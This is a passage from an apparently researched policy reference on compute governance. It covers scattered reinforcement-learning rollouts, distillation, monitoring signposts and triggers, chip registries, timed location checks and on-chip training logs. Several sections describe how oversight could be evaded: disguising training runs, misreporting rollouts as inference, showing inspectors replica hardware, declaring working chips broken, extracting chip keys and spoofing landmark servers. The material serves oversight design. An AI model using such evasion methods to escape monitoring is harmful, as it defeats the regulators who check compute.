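Suppose a developer used this method to spend 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning over 90 days, with four-fifths going to rollouts. At 40% utilisation, the developer would still need about 32,500 H100s, but only 6,500 would have to be at the central site, which would draw about 8 megawatts instead of 41. The other 26,000 could be spread across 520 sites with 50 chips each. The true total would probably be higher, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. The developer would have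 a much smaller central site to hide but would still have to obtain all the chips.

Sites that only download a model and send back text are even less likely than DiLoCo sites to count as "linked data centers" under the November 2026 rule.

### Telling training from use

Rollouts are the main reason cloud providers find reinforcement learning hard to classify. Jaghouar and colleagues generated theirs with vLLM, open-source software that many companies use to serve models to customers. A provider might notice that new model versions keep arriving and all the answers go to one place, but a company testing a model before release, or running thousands of coding agents for its own staff, could look much the same.

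Even the developer has to decide what counts as training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing. Their scheme puts rollouts under internal inference, with evaluations and the company's own coding agents, and has a separate category for customer conversations that later become training data. For every inference job, the company would record the user, the model, and whether the output feeds into training.

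Measurements of power or network traffic can't show which model answers a developer trained on, because the developer can save an answer today and train on it next month. Regulators would have to rely on the developer's records and on auditors able to check them.

### Where Anthropic's computing goes

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to Epoch AI. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of which went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload is therefore a poor guide to how a frontier developer uses compute.

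Little of this research computing would appear in a report on a finished model. If research and development took only half of the $8.9 billion, that half would pay for about 35 training runs of 10^26 operations at $126 million each. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and even ten models of that size would account for about $1.3 billion. The rest of the research half presumably went to experiments, abandoned runs, data generation and work on future models.

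In September 2026, Anthropic published more detail in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July, safety research took about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, or about 12% counting only work done by AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing for its safety classifiers. The figures only separate safety research from everything else, so a regulator couldn't use them to work out how much computing went into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

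Another September figure may matter more for compute rules. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude discovers a better training method, most of the computing behind the discovery will have been inference and experiments. The next model's operation count will include none of that computing, and the better method may even reduce the count.

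Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic describes computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is fair for total computing, which outsiders can compare with bills and chip deliveries, but the split between uses depends on how Anthropic classifies its own work.

### Could limits on pretraining make this worse?

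In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan worries mainly about safety, since reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of teaching a model to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called training environments, and the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The warning also matters for visibility, because a limit on pretraining would push developers from the stage that is easiest to see towards one that they can spread out and that providers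 struggle to recognise.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of that proposal. They consider it worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow development, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

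Thresholds that count total operations are better in this respect. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its count, so a developer can't lower its total by moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could still lower the total by moving work into experiments or data generation, if regulators don't count those towards the model.

### More computing for each answer

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on where this extra inference happens.

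If the extra inference happens mostly when customers use the model, training thresholds lose much of their meaning. Developers would also have less need for a single enormous site, since they could spread inference over many data centres. Ord also sees an advantage for regulators, because published or stolen weights become less dangerous if only people with a lot of computing can get the best results from them.

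The developer could instead use the extra inference in training. It lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, then lets the new model think for a long time too. Ord considers the effects much less certain. At one extreme, each round could make the next more productive and lead to rapid self-improvement before the public sees any of the models.

The computing used to run a model varies widely from user to user. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A model's users together have therefore used as much computing as its training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Covenant-72B that is 3.3 trillion tokens, which all the users of a popular model could reach together but a single user would not. A user who had it write 10 million tokens about one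 problem would use 1.4 × 10^18 operations, about 1/330,000 of the number used to train it.

Inference is also growing quickly. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same amount of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls present compute governance "a governance of training" and finds growing agreement that training thresholds are useful for a first check but aren't enough on their own.

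### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American maths competition, the model's score rose from 8 to 15, and then to 17 when the researchers made it generate more reasoning before answering.

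Those 26 minutes come to about 10^19 operations at 40% utilisation. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 to pretrain the original model, about 350,000 times as many. Thirty problems in one subject are a narrow test, and the original model must already have contained a lot of mathematical knowledge. But a job of that size would fall below any plausible training threshold. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

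The company selling access to the stronger model is best placed to notice distillation, because the copier has to send that model a lot of questions. Anthropic says distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. It has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but it also has customer records that a regulator lacks. If the stronger model's weights are public, the copier can run the model privately and no seller sees the questions.

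### Do the owners stay visible?

Defenders of compute-based oversight can reply that all of this activity still needs chips, and that large amounts of it need large clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out that even open-weight models need specialised chips to run at scale. These chips are usually in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford, so a government knows where it could intervene.

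The reply is convincing for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, split roughly evenly between research and inference. Nobody could overlook a user of that size, whatever its chips were doing. Epoch AI also notes that developers may not control the inference computing that their cloud partners host, so switching chips from serving customers to secret research may be harder than it sounds.

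A duty to report clusters gives a government someone to question about reinforcement learning or internal research agents. The government would still need to ask the right questions. A company that rents many small sites to run rollouts also may not own a reportable cluster.

The reply is much weaker for dangers that don't require large amounts of compute. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. At $1.80 per H100-hour, that would rent eight H100s for about three days.

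## Which signposts would show the assumption failing?

The clearest sign so far is that developers have trained frontier models with fewer operations than the legal thresholds. Most other signposts have changed little, and nobody outside the companies can measure two of the important ones. Governments also need to know how much a signpost can change before it is too late to build an alternative.

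### Tipping points, triggers and lead times

Dutch water planners have a similar problem, because they don't know how fast the sea will rise but may need decades to prepare. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a planning method for such cases that draws partly on RAND's assumption-based planning.

Planners start by asking when each policy will stop meeting its aim. They call this the policy's tipping point, and its timing the "sell-by date". The date depends on how the future unfolds, so a rough range is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now. In a simplified example for the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods, the existing plan would probably work for about 30 years, and improvements would add about ten.

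A replacement takes time to study, prepare and build. This lead time determines the last moment to begin:

- latest start = tipping point − lead time

A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action begins. The signpost should reach that value early enough for the action to be completed in time. If compute rules will stop working in 2031 and their replacement takes four years, work on the replacement must start by 2027, so a trigger that the signpost reaches in 2030 is too late.

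Policymakers can respond to a signpost without completely replacing the rules. The responses Haasnoot and colleagues describe include defending a plan, correcting it, and reassessing it once its critical assumptions have clearly failed. Letting cloud providers compare customer records would defend the present rules, and lowering a threshold would correct them.

### What makes a good signpost

A useful signpost is measurable from public or obtainable data, gives enough warning, and rarely raises false alarms. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, add that it must convince the people who have to act and fit the way their institutions make decisions. For compute rules, it should also test one of the five claims behind the visibility assumption, so that a government knows which rule to change.

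Early signposts are often less convincing than late ones. A minister can ignore a rising sea level more easily than flood damage, for example. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a late signpost. It showed that California's law could miss a serious incident, but only after the incident had happened.

Rare events also make poor signposts. Extreme river flows occur too seldom to reveal a trend in time, so the Dutch planners look at average summer flow as well. Discoveries of secret frontier models would likewise be too rare to give timely warning. The yearly fall in the operations needed to match an existing model should reveal a trend sooner.

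The Dutch programme assigned ten experts from several research institutes to watch for signals. Compute rules could use a similar group, with access to some confidential company data. It would have to report far more often than every six years, the interval at which the Dutch plans are reviewed, because if efficiency improves threefold a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall 729-fold in that time.

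### Ten signposts and their triggers

The triggers below are judgements made for this reference, and no government has adopted them. The claims keep their earlier short names: "operations" (there are very many), "places" (there are few), "signs" (outsiders can see them), "type of work" (training or something else) and "reach" (the regulator's).

| Signpost | Claim | Value, December 2026 | Proposed trigger | Reason for the trigger | Who could collect it |
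|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and cost to match last year's best model | Operations | A sixth to a third of the operations; $15–31 million if the original took 10^26 | A tenth of the operations, or about $9 million | A 10^26 capability would need only 10^25 a year later, and laws change more slowly than that | Independent researchers; government AI institutes with confidential company figures |
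| Frontier models trained below legal thresholds | Operations | Some of Anthropic's below 10^26; none reported below 10^25 | One model | If one leading model escapes a threshold, its successors can too | Regulators, by requiring training totals from all large developers |
| Lag of open-weight models | Operations (a downloader needs no training run) | 3–4 months on general indexes; 8–10 months on tests with private questions | Under 15 months | The US cloud proposal was still unfinished after almost 15 months | Government AI institutes, by testing the models |
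| Largest low-communication run as a share of the largest frontier run | Places | About 1/1,050 | 1/250 | Leaves four years if the gap shrinks fourfold a year | Independent researchers, from published runs |
| Extra computing needed when eight sites train a model instead of one | Places | About 50%, from tests on small models | 10%, on a model with at least 100 billion parameters | At the same rate, 10,000 sites would need 1.5 times as much computing as one site, not six times | Government AI institutes, by repeating published experiments |
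| Largest known training runs that outsiders can match to a site | Signs | About half, in early 2025 | A third | Two runs would lack a known site for every one that has one | Independent researchers, from satellite images and permits |
| Disguised training runs that cloud providers fail to recognise | Type of work | Unknown; 5% errors on undisguised supercomputer jobs | 10% in a realistic test | A developer who tries seven times would have about an even chance of hiding a run | Cloud providers and government AI institutes, using test jobs |
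| Reinforcement learning and other later training, as a share of training operations | Type of work | Unknown; 1–10% when the EU drafted the AI Act | 50% | About 40% of the operations could move to scattered sites if four-fifths of later training is rollouts | Developers, with outside auditors |
| AI computing power with a known owner | Reach | At least 71% | Below 63% | This would undo the rise since the start of 2024 | Independent researchers; export-control agencies, from sales records |
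| AI computing power outside any cluster-reporting duty | Reach | Probably at least 72% | 50% | The duty would miss more computing than it covers | Governments |

### Which signposts have moved?

Three signposts have passed their triggers, for quite different reasons.

Of the signposts, the number of frontier models below the 10^26 threshold has changed the most, or at least public knowledge of it has. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that. Both statements could be true, because the largest models from other companies may be much bigger. But anyone who relied on Sacks's figure would have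 thought leading models were safely above the threshold.

The share of computing power outside any cluster-reporting duty jumped in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, now has no such duty. The jump came from a change in policy rather than technology, and a new rule could reverse it.

The lag between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight equivalent has passed its trigger, though it shows no steady trend. It was already only a few months in 2024, so governments never had time to write new rules before the open equivalent arrived.

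Decentralised training has grown, but its share has barely changed. Epoch AI put the gap with frontier runs at about a thousandfold in December 2025, and the gap was about the same after Covenant-72B. The share of computing power with a known owner has risen from 63% to 71%, which is reassuring. The estimates for matched sites and for the extra computing that eight sites need both date from 2025, so it is unclear whether either has changed since. Some evidence suggests that algorithms have improved faster in 2026, but there is not enough to conclude that efficiency has reached its trigger.

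Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Reinforcement learning's share has almost certainly grown since then, but nobody has published a current figure for the whole industry. Other uses of computing can grow very quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That work is research rather than training, so it would not count toward a model's training compute.

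### When would decentralised training catch up?

The trigger of 1/250 for low-communication runs comes from projecting when they would match the largest frontier runs. The time until the gap closes is:

- T = log(G) / log(d / f)

G is the number of times larger the frontier run is, d is the yearly growth of decentralised runs, and f is the yearly growth of frontier runs. The calculation starts in March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B and G was about 1,050. If decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, as Epoch AI found for past years, the gap shrinks fourfold a year:

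- T = log(1,050) / log(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

That gives spring 2031, slightly earlier than Epoch AI's own projection of mid-2031.

Suppose a fallback takes four years: about one to pass a law and three to develop chip-level verification and install it widely. That estimate is plausible but uncertain, given that California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047 and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expected the technical work to take a few years.

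| Decentralised growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Gap closes | Latest start for the fallback | Share of the frontier run at that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | Spring 2031 | Spring 2027 | 1/256 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | Spring 2036 | Spring 2032 | 1/16 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | Never | None | None |
| 20-fold | 3-fold | Late 2029 | Late 2025 | 1/1,975 |
| 20-fold | No growth | Summer 2028 | Summer 2024 | 1/160,000 |

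In the first row, the gap shrinks fourfold each year, or 256-fold over the four years the fallback needs. The fallback therefore has to begin when decentralised runs reach 1/256 of the frontier, rounded to 1/250 in the proposed trigger. A fallback that needed only three years could begin at 1/64.

If decentralised runs grow tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, the latest date for starting a fallback moves back five years. At fivefold, roughly the growth rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they never catch up with the frontier. Growth at the frontier matters just as much. OpenAI's spending on computing grows threefold a year, according to You. If its largest training runs grew at the same rate and set the pace for the industry, while decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, it would already be too late to start a four-year fallback.

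The projection compares numbers of operations and ignores the extra operations needed when a training run is split across many sites. If a run on 10,000 sites needs six times as many operations to produce an equally good model, the first row's closing date moves from spring 2031 to mid-2032, and the latest start moves to mid-2028.

The result also depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. The table uses Grok 4, but compared with the frontier Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Covenant-72B is already at 1/210 or more, which is past the trigger. A monitoring group should therefore publish both the ratio to the largest run, which is better for tracking who can build the biggest models, and the ratio to the smallest frontier model, which is better for judging whether decentralised projects could build a very capable one.

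A stricter tipping point would be the first decentralised run of 10^26 operations, regardless of how large frontier runs are by then. That could happen around the end of 2027 if decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year, or in mid-2029 if they grow fivefold. In either case, a government that needs four years should already have started. It would still have four years only if decentralised runs grew less than about threefold a year.

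A network that recruits strangers is hard to keep secret, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. Public runs are a useful signpost mainly because they show how well the same methods would work for a private organisation using its own sites.

### False alarms

Decentralised training could stop growing soon after it reaches a trigger. If decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, decentralised runs would reach the 1/250 trigger in early 2027. If their networks could grow no larger than Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, they would stall a few months later at about 2 × 10^25 operations and never catch up. If their networks could grow as large as Bitcoin's mining network, the runs could continue growing to about 3 × 10^27 operations. The government would see much the same evidence in both cases when it had to decide.

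A government can limit the harm from a false alarm by acting in stages. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen suggest calling a signal strong if a statistical test gives less than a 5% chance of seeing such a trend when nothing has changed, and weak if the chance is up to 25%. Weak signals can justify research and preparation, while expensive construction usually needs a strong one. With data from only three large decentralised runs, such a test would mean little, so experts would have to judge the signal's strength. It would be sensible to fund chip-verification prototypes when the share reaches 1/500, and to begin legislating and installing the technology at 1/250.

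Efficiency estimates can raise a different kind of false alarm when a new method, like the Transformer, helps large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Researchers should therefore test a new method at several sizes before anyone lowers a threshold because of it.

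An apparent change in trend can also come from random variation or a change of method. Ho and colleagues found growth of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a year at 0.6 would be poor evidence of an acceleration. Epoch AI moved its own capability index to a new statistical model in November 2026, as listed in its *Our latest work*. If the open-weight lag on that index appears to change, researchers should recalculate the older figures with the new statistical model before concluding that open models have caught up.

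Better algorithms reduce the operations needed to match last year's model, push frontier models below thresholds, and help open-weight developers catch up. Three signposts could therefore reach their triggers together without providing three independent pieces of evidence. The low-communication share and the ownership figures depend on other things, so they are worth watching even though neither has moved much in a worrying direction.

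### Signposts that developers can hide or shape

Developers decide whether and when to disclose their training totals. Anthropic's disclosure helps its business by making the company look efficient, but it also strengthens the case for a lower threshold. According to IT之家, the company expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect it more than most other developers. That makes the disclosure more believable than a claim that would help Anthropic avoid regulation. Regulators still shouldn't depend on companies volunteering such figures, and the European Commission already has the power to request them.

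The share of later training is the easiest signpost to manipulate. A developer could record reinforcement-learning rollouts as ordinary inference or leave the generation of training data out of the total. Dean and Larsen propose logging every workload, but they argue that the basic version would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

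An error of that size would be acceptable for deciding whether later training had passed 50%, but far too large for ruling out a hidden run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Six percent of that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The open-weight lag depends on developers' business decisions as well as their technical ability. A developer can keep a strong model private for months, which lengthens the published lag, and then release it without warning. A government that saw a nine-month lag and assumed it had nine months to prepare could have much less time.

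Cloud companies have a conflict of interest when reporting how well they can classify workloads. A company might say it can't recognise training in order to avoid new duties, or exaggerate its accuracy if it sells monitoring services. Government testers could avoid relying on these reports by renting chips under ordinary customer accounts and disguising some of their own training runs.

### Signals that come too late

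Public lists of AI models are always somewhat out of date. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* leaves out data from 2024 because new models reach the list it uses only months after release. The list also covers only notable models, such as ones that are widely cited, have more than a million monthly users, or cost over $1 million to train. A group that cheaply matched last year's best model and kept it private would probably never appear on the list.

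Sudden changes may give no useful warning. Thieves could publish a frontier model's weights overnight, or a company could train across small sites for a year before describing its method in a paper. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky, for example when flood defences take decades to build and being late would be disastrous. In such cases, planners have to decide before a signal appears.

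The same applies to any fallback that has to be built into chips. Chips sold without the necessary features may stay in use for years, so a government that responds as soon as a signpost reaches its trigger will still have a large stock of older hardware to deal with.

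## Could tracking individual chips replace watching clusters?

Governments could detect some scattered training runs by tracking chips, because spreading a run over small sites hides the buildings without reducing the number of chips. But a record of where chips are doesn't show what they are doing. The hardware that could show this is mostly still at the design stage.

### What scattering leaves in view

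A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Spreading it over 10,000 sites would raise that to about 195,000 under Epoch AI's sixfold penalty, and every one of those chips would still have to be manufactured and sold.

With a complete record of chips, regulators would no longer have to rely on training happening in a few places that outsiders can see. They would still rely on frontier training taking very many operations and on having power over the chips' owners, and someone would still have to tell training from other work.

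The five biggest American owners hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. If the total is 40 million H100-equivalents, everybody else holds 11.6 million, so at most about 360 other owners could have 32,500 each. The true number must be far smaller, because many owners have only a few chips. A regulator with a complete record could question every owner with at least 32,500.

A registry would help much less against strangers who pool their chips. The 70 or more contributors to Covenant-72B would have looked like ordinary owners in it, since each needed only eight chips.

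### Registries and random inspections

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates a chip registry "near-term", meaning the registry needs engineering but no fundamental research. The registry would use a unique identifier to track each chip from the factory to its destruction.

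*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a way to track exported chips. Owners would tell BIS whenever they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would mail those chips to a nearby US trade office. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back within a day or two. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests giving owners a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to fetch a chip from another country.

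The number of inspections needed is:

- n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of registered chips, N is the number of missing chips that BIS wants to be able to detect, and p is the required confidence. Each random pick has a chance of 1 − N/S of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that n picks all do so is (1 − N/S)^n, and BIS wants that to be no more than 1 − p. With a million chips, 10,000 missing and 90% confidence:

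- n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229 inspections

Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on exported goods of all kinds in 2021, so the number is manageable. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost around $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and equipment that BIS would need however many chips it inspected.

The formula assumes that a diverted chip always fails its inspection. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the inspected company submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, and that inspectors check them on arrival and confirm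 that the equipment works.

Owners could also evade a chip registry by reporting working chips as broken. At one US supercomputing centre, staff physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips a year. At that rate, owners of 40 million H100-equivalents would report 180,000 as broken each year, enough for five runs of 10^26 operations if the chips still worked. A registry would therefore need proof of destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty that would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage, special elimination facilities, or time-limited transit between them.

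Random sampling also can't find chips that nobody registered. Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in Iraq, where they concentrated on checking facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an international body compare the registry with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large buyers. A chip that left the factory but was never registered would show up as a discrepancy.

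Even an imperfect registry would provide information that is hard to get now. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips, on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 how many chips Megaspeed had received, he gave evasive answers, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). A registry that covered resales would contain that number if sellers reported honestly.

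### Timing a chip's reply

Inspectors can visit only a sample of chips, whereas a location check over the internet could cover every chip that is switched on and connected. It works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the reply came from that chip.
3. The server measures how long the round trip took.
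4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than:

- d = v × t / 2

Light travels 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. In glass fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. If a landmark in Singapore got a reply that quickly, the chip couldn't be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

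The real distance is usually shorter than the calculated maximum, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export enforcement. The method works worst near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

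More landmarks help. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that a global network would need 39 to 500 of them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the year to January 2025.

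CSET compared five kinds of location check, including posting chips to an office and inspecting them by video. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspection and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise also says timed replies have serious limitations and would need inspectors to follow up.

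Someone with physical access might defeat tracking by extracting a chip's secret key and letting another device respond in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. An attacker could also take over a landmark server, or use unusually fast connections to mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays.

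A chip can't respond to a location check while it is packed in a crate. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put physical trackers in some shipments they considered likely to go to China. This method suits a few suspicious shipments better than a whole year's chip production.

It is also hard to tell why a chip has failed to report. If one in a thousand chips were offline at any moment for repairs or because of a network fault, that would be 40,000 out of 40 million H100-equivalents, more than a run of 10^26 operations needs. Investigators would have to look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never comes online.

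### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have built a rudimentary version of the location check for H100s. Nvidia has since developed its own, which customers install themselves, and it uses Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in, according to TechInformed. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The service is optional, and smugglers have strong reasons to avoid it. It can't track owners who don't use it, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

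The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the bill as introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

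Commerce could choose timed replies, on-site audits or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Owners who know the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Commerce could fix that in its rules, since the quoted text doesn't forbid surprise visits.

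In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make Foster's account easy to believe.

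In November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. Even if it passes, it will cover only chips abroad, leaving most of the world's AI computing power, which is in the United States, untracked. Congress designed it to catch smugglers, and a government that wanted to find secret training would need a much broader law.

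A regulator can also know a chip's correct location and learn very little from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster with ties to China. The chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia would have passed a location check. A regulator also needs the cloud company's customer records.

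### Chips that record their work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how chips themselves could keep evidence of training:

1. From time to time, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine the logs of a random sample of chips.
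4. The developer matches each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides then check that training as the transcript describes would have produced the snapshot.

The developer would show inspectors hashes, short codes calculated from the snapshots and transcripts, so it wouldn't have to reveal its data or model. The evidence would be on each chip, so the method should also work for runs on scattered chips, including runs by strangers who pool their hardware. If a chip only generates attempts for reinforcement learning, its snapshots would show a series of slightly different models. That would be a useful clue, though a company testing new versions could leave similar snapshots.

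Shavit presents the design as a set of open technical problems, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has yet proved such protocols secure.

H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, which makes counting operations look simpler. But engineers built those counters for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design, which nobody had fabricated by April 2026, would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip.

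Chips could also be designed to need a licence that expires. One design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling some essential circuitry. Each block has a work allowance and stops when the allowance runs out, unless the chip receives a new signed licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. A gentler scheme from RAND would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel already sells a commercial version of this idea, in processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but no version exists that can withstand a hostile government with the chip in its laboratory.

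The readiness ratings in the table come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The times come from that paper, from Avellar and Grunewald, and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Mechanism | What it could do | Readiness, April 2026 | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in person | Confirm that a chip is present | Deployable | About a year to set up |
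| Registry | Identify the owner | Near-term | About a year |
| Timed replies | Give a rough location | Near-term | One year, or two to four |
| Tamper-resistant operation counter | Measure total training | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |
| Training logs that inspectors can check | Link a chip to a particular run | Needs research | No estimate |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Verify operations, data and methods | Needs research | Several years for high security |
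| Training that several governments must approve | Block a run without consent | Speculative | No estimate |

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build hardware that rival states could use to check each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also suggested fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on their connections. These could be ready sooner, but they would measure only energy and traffic, not what the chips were calculating.

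### How long would the old chips last?

Any feature that needs new hardware starts with a large stock of chips that lack it. The share of old computing power after t years, if owners scrap nothing, is:

- old share = 1 / g^t

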